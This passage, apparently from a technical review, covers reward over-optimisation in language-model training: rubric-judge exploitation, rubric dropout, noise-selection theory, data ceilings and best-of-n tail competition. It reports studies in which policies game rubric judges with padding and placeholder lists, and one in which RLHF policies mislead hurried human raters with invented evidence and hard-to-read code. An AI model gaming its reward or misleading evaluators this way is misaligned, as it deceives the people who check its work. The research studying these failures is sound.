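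People labelled the training comparisons and GPT-4 judged the results, so the proxy and the evaluator had less in common than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A language-model judge can detect an incoherent or inaccurate summary without having been trained on the proxy's data, but it can also be biased. Such judges tend to favour one position, so the team randomised the order of the summaries. This doesn't correct for a bias towards a particular style, which annotators may share.

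### Rubrics graded by a stronger model

For open-ended tasks, developers often replace the learned reward model with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. This model is usually an existing general-purpose model that has not been trained on comparisons for the task.

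Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the full rise and fall with rewards of this kind. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to separate benchmark questions. Claude's score was the gold reward. Claude cost about 20 times as much to run, so the team could afford it only for these tests.

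In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, gold and proxy reward both rose at first. Gold reward peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while proxy reward climbed to 72%. Gold reward fell much further in the science run, dropping about 22 points from its peak of 67.5% by step 600. Poor transfer to new questions alone can't explain these declines, because both judges graded the same benchmark answers and the proxy score kept rising.

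Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge can't explain the declines either, because a judge that is always too strict would lower the whole curve without changing its shape. They acknowledge that a judge could become stricter as the policy's style changes, and their experiment does not exclude this. But the outputs suggest a real loss of quality. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit. The judges also disagreed mostly in one direction. At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini gave credit and Claude refused it on 41.5% of all graded criteria, while the reverse happened on 2.5%.

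The team suspected that the policy was exploiting a reward that never changed. Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized", and a policy can meet them on every prompt by opening each answer with a bulleted summary. To counter this, the team used rubric dropout, which removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The tests use the full rubric.

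| Training of the 8B model | Medical: peak gold | Medical: mean, steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold | Science: mean, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout had little effect on the peaks and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout scales every answer's average advantage over its group by the same constant and adds noise, which is greatest for an answer whose advantage depends on one criterion. A shortcut that satisfies a single criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a generally better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

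Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria restate one requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%. In the 8-billion-parameter runs, block dropout added another 0.8 points of gold reward on medical questions and 1.5 on science.

The result only partly supports the suspicion that the fixed rubric causes the decline. The science policy still lost 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped at random, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. Either the fixed rubric causes only part of the decline, or random dropping leaves the reward predictable enough to exploit.

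Nearly every result comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which the team trained twice with ordinary 50% dropout. Gold reward averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. That difference is larger than the two-point gain in the 8-billion-parameter medical run, so chance could explain that gain. The seven-point gain on science is harder to attribute to chance.

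### Runs in which gold reward levels off

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also trained against GPT-4o-mini on medical and science rubrics, but they found something closer to a plateau. They mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and their gold evaluator was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that applied the same rubrics as the training judge. Using models from three developers reduces the influence of any one model's biases. The proxy score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off.

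Even so, the policy increasingly received credit it didn't deserve. At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited and measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run and from 63% to 75% in the science run. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on medical questions, which fits Gao and colleagues' tentative finding that policy size matters little. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed below 30% and showed no upward trend.

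A policy's score can plateau under one evaluator but fall under another that uses different criteria. The team also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote independently of the training data. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained against the strong judge kept improving until the end. Yang and colleagues also tested on independently written rubrics, which may be one reason they saw a clear fall with the same training judge.

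Removing the rubric altogether made a greater difference. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the medical policy trained against the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

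The rubrics probably explain much of this reversal. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of their weight, so a policy gains little by leaving out errors or padding. The panel may undervalue completeness when it has no rubric, but that would not explain the lower marks for factual correctness. A stronger judge can apply a rubric accurately and still miss a decline, because it uses the same incomplete rubric as the proxy.

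Stronger judges may make the same kinds of mistakes as weaker ones. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly identical. The most common mistake was giving credit for a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore don't rule out errors common to the panel and the training judges. They found that the panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. That comparison covers individual criteria, so it doesn't show which policy writes better answers overall.

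The team also tried a signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the signal reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. Since it measures closeness to the rubric, it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

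Evaluator error is easier to study when researchers introduce it deliberately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to a rubric judge and studies how they lead to reward hacking during training.

### Human raters and checkable answers

Human raters come closer to the real objective than any model does, and Stiennon and colleagues saw the decline in the raters' judgements. Bai and colleagues regarded human comparison of policies saved at different points in training as the rigorous test of a reward model, but a slow and expensive one. People can still be wrong when they have little time or errors are hard to find, and an objective check of correctness can reveal their mistakes.

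Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared human approval with correctness on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained it with PPO against a task-specific reward model and, separately, against a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes, which users of that website cast on pairs of answers. In the programming task, a program earned reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, so the proxy was not a learned model. The team chose this proxy because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

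The team then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience. Raters had three minutes to judge a reading answer and ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after training. After training, correctness barely improved, but raters approved more of the outputs in all three cases.

| Task and proxy | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after |
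|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the rater's first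 one. When the team trained models to maximise correctness itself, as a control, correctness improved and wrong answers misled raters far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results. They reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

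Their criticism mainly concerns whether ordinary RLHF produces such policies. Even if the bugs did cause the hacking, the raters still judged real outputs from a badly over-optimised policy and approved more of the wrong ones. The results are therefore some evidence that hurried raters can miss a failure to improve, but weak evidence about how often normal training leads to this. Wen and colleagues also compared policies only before and after training, so their results can't show when any turning point occurred.

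A check for correctness is less open to dispute than a person's approval, but it measures fewer qualities. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented explanation. Similarly, the benchmark tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task could show that a program failed but not that it had become harder to read. Most qualities that people want from an assistant have no such test.

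### When the gold evaluator is also a learned model

A learned evaluator's score is true quality plus that evaluator's error. A fall in gold reward therefore means that quality fell, the evaluator's error became more negative on the newer outputs, or both. A constant error doesn't affect the change in score, but one that grows with optimisation can move the turning point a long way.

Suppose that true quality in the earlier best-of-n example follows d − 0.2d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and that the proxy reward equals d. Quality then peaks at 6.25 nats, and the proxy's error is 0.2d². A gold model that shares half of that error gives scores of d − 0.1d², which peak at 25 nats. By then true quality is back where it started, so a developer who stopped at the measured peak would have lost the whole improvement. If the gold model shares a fraction s of the proxy's error,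 the measured peak in this example comes at 1/(1 − s)² times the KL divergence at which true quality peaks.

This calculation assumes that the gold model's only errors are ones it shares with the proxy. An evaluator that increasingly penalised some harmless style would place the turning point too early, or show one that doesn't exist. A measured decline is therefore good evidence that the two evaluators have come to disagree about the changes training is making. It is good evidence of falling quality when evaluators with different weaknesses also find it, or when people can see the damage in the outputs, as with the garbled summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' work. A plateau needs the same checks, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment judges using a rubric found no decline, while the same judges found a substantial one without it.

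## Selection on noise and the limit set by the data

A reward model can be right on average and still overrate the outputs an optimiser picks. Suppose three outputs all have a gold reward of zero, and the proxy scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because picking the highest score favours outputs with positive errors. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

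Outputs usually differ in gold reward, so part of what the optimiser selects is real quality. If the errors are normally distributed, an exact formula gives the size of that part.

### Gold reward when the proxy is gold plus noise

Let X be an output's gold reward and Z an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. The proxy reward is P = X + Z. Define

k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

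and consider the quantity X − kP. Its covariance with P is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero. When two variables are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so X − kP averages zero whatever value P takes. Therefore

E[X | P = p] = kp

If the means are not zero, the same formula applies to deviations from them. Gao and colleagues give this result and show that it also holds approximately for any sufficiently small error when gold reward is normally distributed.

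When gold reward and error have equal variances, k is one half, so outputs with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold score of 1.5. If both variances are 1, a formula in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (2021) gives the gold scores of these outputs a variance of 0.5, so about one in sixty of them is worse than a typical output from the reference policy.

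Best-of-n chooses outputs by their proxy reward alone, so its average gold reward is k times its average proxy reward. With both variances equal to 1, the averages are:

| n | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between proxy and gold reward keeps widening, but gold reward never falls. A noisier proxy only slows the rise. If the error had nine times the variance of gold reward, gold reward would rise a tenth as much as proxy reward.

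Gold rewards need not be normal for this to hold. In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) studied how to choose among boxes with hidden rewards and noisy estimates. They proved that if every estimate has normal noise of the same size, the expected reward never falls as the estimate rises, whatever the distribution of rewards. To see why, let the noise have variance τ². Given a score p, a possible gold reward x has a weight proportional to its original probability times exp(−x²/2τ²) times exp(px/τ²). Only the last factor depends on p, so a higher score tilts a fixed distribution towards higher gold rewards, and the average never falls. Stronger optimisation tilts a policy towards higher proxy rewards in the same way.

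The condition that the noise is the same size for every output matters a great deal. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues showed that if a few options have much larger noise than the rest, choosing the highest estimate can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Suppose the proxy is exact for 99% of outputs but has an error with standard deviation 100 for the other 1%. With gold rewards of unit variance, best-of-10 gains about 1.5, because most batches contain none of the noisy outputs. At n = 1,000, nearly every batch contains several, one of them is almost always selected, and the gain drops to about 0.04. It doesn't drop below zero, because a higher gold reward never reduces an output's chance of being selected when errors are independent of quality. Across all outputs, these errors are not normally distributed, so the formula above no longer applies.

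The usual remedy, from Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper on the optimizer's curse (quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*), is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge by Bayes' rule. The options are then ranked by their posterior means, which are their expected values given the estimates. If all the noise is the same size, this multiplies every score by the same k, so the same output wins but its score is no longer inflated. If the noise varies, the unreliable scores shrink most and a different output may win. In the last example, a score of 150 from the unreliable group would shrink to 0.015.

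### How much of the fitted curve is noise

Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, so they concluded that either their proxies' errors violated the assumptions above or another mechanism was at work. They still treated α as an indication of how much reward was lost to selection on noise. Because the proxy reward rose roughly linearly with d (√KL), they took the difference between its slope and α as the size of that loss.

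The equal-variance example illustrates their point. If the proxy is normal with standard deviation s, tilting the reference policy with strength 1/β raises the average proxy reward by s²/β, at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). If d is the square root of that divergence, the proxy reward rises by √2·s·d. In this example s is √2, so the proxy reward rises by 2d and the gold reward by d. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, α would be 1 with no downward bend, and the proxy's slope would exceed the gold reward's by 1.

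This difference is hard to interpret, however, because their rescaling of the proxies also removes most of the exaggeration that comes from noise. In the example, the scaling constant would be about 0.42, and the rescaled proxy would rise by 0.85d, slightly less than gold. Pure normal noise would then leave no shortfall in the slopes, though it would still lower α from 1.41 for a perfect proxy to 1 for this one.

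The reinforcement learning results fit this reading poorly. Larger proxies make smaller errors, which should raise α, but Gao and colleagues found that the same α fit every proxy size. This may be because much of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes unrelated to reward, which would affect α regardless of proxy size.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

The calculations so far take the proxy's errors as given, but in practice they depend on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad and colleagues asked how much gold reward any method could gain from M comparisons, whatever reward model it used. Their theoretical model treats the task as choosing an answer from a list:

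- There is a large stock of possible answers. Their gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, independently of the other answers and of its reward.
- The data consist of M pairs of answers, each with a label for the preferred one. Whoever picked the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the prompts to come.
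- The reference policy picks a suitable answer without any knowledge of rewards, so its average gold reward is μ.
- The optimised policy can use the labels. Its gain is its average gold reward minus μ, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K.

The first limit comes from the KL budget. For any policy, average reward minus β times the KL divergence is at most β log Z, because the tilted policy achieves exactly that. Setting β to 1 and calling the reward f gives

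average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the reference policy)

Now let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. Under the reference policy R is normal, so the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so it holds for the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. The result is the limit on any optimiser quoted earlier:

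gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM suit a given prompt. The labels say nothing about any other answer, so its expected reward is still μ. The policy can only gain by choosing a suitable answer that appeared in the comparisons, and it can never do better than the best of them. Let B be the amount by which that best answer exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Since e^(tB) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the suitable compared answers, its average is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). The exponential curves upwards, so t times the average of B is at most the log of that quantity. The rest of the proof is the same as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K:

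gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

If one answer in a hundred suits any given prompt, so that p = 0.01, the limits are:

| Comparisons, M | Suitable compared answers, at most | Ceiling on gain | KL at which both limits agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 2.87σ | 4.1 nats |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 4.17σ | 8.7 nats |
| 3,000,000 | 60,000 | 4.69σ | 11.0 nats |

Increasing the data a hundredfold raises the ceiling by 45%, and a further tenfold increase raises it by 12%. The last column shows the most optimisation the data could support. These divergences correspond to about 165, 16,300 and 163,000 samples under the best-of-n formula. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM).

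The true limit may be well below this ceiling, because the proof lets the policy use the exact gold reward of every compared answer. To find how much of the gain is achievable, Aouad and colleagues considered comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers once, which reveals their complete order. The policy then picks the best of a random sample of the suitable answers, small enough to stay within the KL budget. For large budgets the gain approaches σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). For very large datasets, the square root around M halves the logarithm, so this gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The gap is larger at realistic sizes. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the ordering covers 774 answers, of which about eight suit a given prompt. The best of eight is about 1.4σ above average, a third of the ceiling.

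Noisy labels give the same growth for large datasets. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can rank answers by the share of comparisons each one wins. As each answer is compared with more of the other answers, that share becomes more reliable and the loss from wrong labels shrinks towards zero.

The quantity p is the hardest to connect to a real system. In the theoretical model, data about one prompt helps with another only if the same answer suits both. Real reward models can score answers they have never seen, because they learn which features people prefer. If p counted only repeated answers, it would be close to zero for new prompts, and the theory would predict almost no gain. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises, and they don't estimate it. The theory's prediction of how gains grow with data is therefore more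 convincing than its prediction of their size.

### How well the measured peaks fit

Aouad and colleagues tested this growth in their larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt for the 70-billion-parameter gold model to label. They trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They ran best-of-n on new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (8.0 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. They also approximated tilting by reweighting the same 8,192 answers per prompt.

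For each combination of proxy size, labels and method, they fitted a + b·f(M) to the peaks at ten dataset sizes, using four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each fit explains. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the √log M and log M fits, corrected for the number of tests.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | p-value |
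|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.392 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.708 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 1.000 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.002 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they separate √log M from log M much less clearly. For the smallest proxy the difference in fit was not significant, and log M fitted slightly better when a third of the labels were wrong. The evidence for √log M comes mainly from the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, where Aouad and colleagues report significant differences for both methods.

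This is partly because the range of data is too narrow. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range its square root is almost a linear function of log M. Even if the peaks followed one formula perfectly, the other would fit them with an R² of about 0.998.

The amount of training also rose with the amount of data. Each training step used 600 comparisons and each proxy trained for one pass, so the smallest dataset gave a single step and the largest gave 500. Some of the improvement could therefore come from longer training. Extra passes over the same data barely helped Gao and colleagues' proxies, but that test covered a much smaller range of data and used different models.

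The gold rewards didn't fit the theory's normal distribution exactly either. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. They see the law's good fits as a sign that it holds even when its assumptions aren't fully met.

An appendix plots full best-of-n curves for four dataset sizes, but the fits use only the height of each peak. They don't describe where gold reward peaks or how quickly it falls afterwards, so they don't test the recommended KL budget.

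### Why the ceiling does not produce a decline

Aouad and colleagues warn that a KL budget growing faster than log(pM) risks over-optimisation. Their theorems don't predict a decline, however, and one step in their proof rules it out for the proxy they use. That proxy gives each answer the posterior mean of its gold reward, its average over everything that the data T leave uncertain:

r̂(i) = E[Rᵢ | T]

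Suppose a policy uses the data and the prompt to choose answer i with probability πᵢ. It has no other information about gold rewards, so

expected gold reward = Σ πᵢ E[Rᵢ | T] = Σ πᵢ r̂(i) = expected proxy reward

Expected proxy reward and expected gold reward are equal for every policy chosen using the data, including one that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. A larger KL budget can't reduce the highest proxy reward available, so it can't reduce expected gold reward either. Gold reward levels off once the policy has used all the information in the data. The optimizer's curse has no effect here because each score is already discounted for noise, like the proxy score of 3 that shrank to 1.5.

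A proxy doesn't have to equal the posterior mean to avoid a decline in gold reward. In the normal-noise example, optimising the unshrunk score raises that score twice as much as it raises gold reward, but gold reward still rises because the score ranks outputs in the same order as the posterior mean. For best-of-n and tilting, gold reward can fall only if some outputs with higher proxy scores have lower expected gold rewards.

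Ordinary reward-model training can produce such a ranking. Suppose one answer won its only comparison and another won 19 out of 20, all against randomly chosen opponents and with correct labels. The first is the better of two random answers, so its expected gold reward is 0.56σ above average. The second is the runner-up among 21, so its expected gold reward is 1.43σ above average. But if a Bradley–Terry fit gave every answer its own score and simply maximised the probability of the labels, the unbeaten answer would rank first, because raising its score always improves the fit. A wider search would find more of these barely tested winners. Real reward models share parameters across answers, which limits such extremes, but the usual training loss has no term that pulls a score towards the average when an answer has few comparisons.

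The equality holds on average over the gold rewards that are possible given the data, and only if the prior beliefs about them are right. A single proxy could be a correct posterior mean and still be wrong by chance. Errors on unrelated answers would mostly cancel over many prompts, but an error that affects all of them, such as too much credit for length, would not. Chance is a poor explanation for the declines in earlier experiments, though, because the declines appeared with many separately trained proxies.

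### When the starting policy is better than the proxy can show

This model assumes that the reference policy does no better than a random suitable answer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) drops that assumption in a closely related model, where optimising even a posterior mean can lead to a decline in true reward.

They consider an agent that knows its environment completely and brings about the attainable outcome that scores highest on its proxy. Its designer must supply the proxy before knowing which outcomes will be attainable. Doing nothing in particular is fairly safe, because it takes skill to cause great harm. In their example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network controlling its joints falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random reward function would rearrange the world in some arbitrary way,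 which would almost certainly be much worse.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V, set between these two levels. Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/q) · [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

A capable agent has some average chance of bringing about each outcome, and q is the highest of these chances. The number v is the average value of maximising an uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. The first factor is large because the designer needs a long list of acceptable outcomes in case most turn out to be impossible. The second factor reflects how hard it is to identify even one acceptable outcome.

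With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and q equal to one in a million, the theorem requires 2.3 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so at least 2.3 million comparisons would be necessary. That is a lot of human labelling, but less than 300 kilobytes of information. Marklund and colleagues suggest that far more could be needed, because describing one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem would give numbers that large only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

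The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another. This is a severe restriction, because learned reward models depend on generalisation. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If attainability were instead independent within a group, a group of a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, would contain at least one attainable outcome 63% of the time. The requirement in the example would then drop from 2.3 million bits to about 4 bits. The result's practical importance therefore depends heavily on how attainability varies among similar outcomes.

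The model is more useful here for its results on posterior means, which Marklund and colleagues call coherent proxies. Their proof starts from these and reaches the same requirement. Suppose 1% of attainable outcomes are safe, 90% of default policies lead to safe outcomes, and a coherent proxy has enough information to find outcomes that are safe 20% of the time. The proxy's forecast for the outcome it selects is correct, as the equality above requires, and 20% is much better than 1%. But the agent has given up a default that was safe 90% of the time, because the proxy used only information about outcomes and did not account for the tendency of default behaviour to produce good ones.

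Light optimisation can still help. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the default policies differ in true value, then however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy and some strength of KL-penalised optimisation do better than the default. They construct the proxy by adding independent noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. As optimisation strength increases from zero, expected true reward initially rises at a rate proportional to the variance of true reward among the default policies, so a small amount of optimisation always brings an expected gain. If the proxy also contains less information than the main theorem requires, full optimisation ends in catastrophe, so true reward must rise and then fall.

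A language model's reference policy learned from human writing, so its ordinary answers are far better than arbitrary text. Comparisons among those answers provide little evidence about how much worse other text can be. A reward model fitted to them could give scores that are reasonable estimates based on the comparisons alone, and gold reward could still fall once the policy moves away from the kind of text it started with.

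## The tails of the reward error

When n = 100, 63% of best-of-n winners come from the top 1% of the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward, and over 99% come from the top 5%. A reward model that ranks ordinary outputs well can therefore still mislead a strong optimiser if its worst errors are among the outputs it scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) also concludes, from a theoretical analysis of training against a flawed reward, that accuracy matters most in the high-reward region. It proposes taking example responses from sources other than the policy and having a second language model turn them into a grading rubric for each prompt. A rubric is meant to ignore irrelevant features of a response, but the runs by Yang and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues show that policies can exploit rubrics too.

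Reward errors can do damage even when they affect only a small share of responses. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built proxies that equalled the gold reward except among the top-scoring responses, where gold reward fell as proxy reward rose. Under best-of-n, gold reward rose and then fell as n increased. Even when only the top 5% of scores were wrong, a less greedy way of choosing among the samples gave about 10% more gold reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

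### Correct and wrong answers compete for the top score

Questions with checkable answers are the simplest case, because gold reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer in the batch scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses best-of-n by comparing these two maxima.

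Suppose a reward model gives correct answers normally distributed scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers scores with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. When n is small this multiplier is small too, so the means decide the contest. When n is large the standard deviations decide it. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the two maxima draw level when

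μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n)

Solving for n gives the crossover:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If the spreads differ by 0.5 and the means differ by 1, the crossover occurs at e², or about 7 samples. Doubling the difference in means moves it to e⁸, or about 3,000 samples, because the exponent depends on the square of that difference.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as an approximate scale, not the exact peak. It matched the peak well in their simulations, but it can be far too high. The table gives the accuracy of best-of-n for both examples, with σc = 1, σw = 1.5 and half of all answers correct.

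| n | Mean difference 1 (n* ≈ 7) | Mean difference 2 (n* ≈ 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 82% |
| 25 | 58% | 87% |
| 100 | 45% | 85% |
| 3,000 | 12% | 72% |

In the first example, accuracy peaks near n = 5, close to n*. In the second, it peaks near n = 25 and has fallen 15 points by n*. Accuracy starts to fall when wrong answers begin to catch up with correct ones, which can happen long before they draw level.

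Gold reward declines when higher proxy scores go with lower expected gold reward, which can happen if scores are more widely spread among wrong answers than among correct ones. In the first example, with wrong scores centred on 0, an answer that scores 1.8 has a 69% chance of being correct, the highest at any score. The chance falls to 37% at a score of 4 and 12% at a score of 5. When the noise was larger for a random 1% of outputs, strong selection reduced the gain in gold reward to about zero. Here the noise is larger for wrong answers specifically, so accuracy falls below its starting level.

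### Four shapes of curve

The shape of the whole curve depends on two separate comparisons. With two samples, the proxy's choice matters only if exactly one of them is correct. Accuracy therefore rises from n = 1 to n = 2 whenever a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. As n grows without limit, only the upper tails of the two distributions matter. Combining the two comparisons gives four phases:

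| Phase | Condition when scores are normal | Accuracy at very large n |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Correct answers have the higher mean and at least as wide a spread | Approaches 100% |
| Rise, then fall | Correct answers have the higher mean, wrong answers the wider spread | Approaches 0% |
| Fall, then rise | Wrong answers have the higher mean, correct answers the wider spread | Approaches 100% |
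| Steady decline | Wrong answers have the higher mean and at least as wide a spread | Approaches 0% |

Developers often check how frequently a reward model prefers the better of two answers. This tests the first comparison but gives little information about the second, so a reward model could score well and still belong to the second phase.

The analysis also applies to scores that are not normally distributed. By a standard theorem on extreme values, the distribution of the maximum of many draws from almost any common distribution approaches one of three forms, depending on whether the upper tail is bounded, falls at least roughly exponentially or falls like a power. The outcome depends only on how the upper tail of scores for correct answers compares with the upper tail for incorrect ones. Accuracy can therefore keep improving even when the proxy's scores are very heavy-tailed overall,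 provided that correct answers have the heavier tail.

Even in the best phase, an imperfect proxy improves slowly as the number of samples, n, grows. A perfect judge fails only when every sample is wrong, so its failure rate shrinks exponentially with n. If 5% of answers are correct, it fails 0.6% of the time at n = 100. Yano and colleagues find that when scores are normally distributed, an imperfect proxy's failure rate shrinks roughly like a power of n.

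### Real scores and a stopping rule

Yano and colleagues tested these conditions on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics and programming. Each pair had 10,000 answers of known correctness, which six open reward models scored. They published averages for three combinations of problem set and language model, giving 18 cases across the six reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the greater variance in 16. At the level of individual problems, 71% showed both features, which eventually produce a decline if scores are normally distributed.

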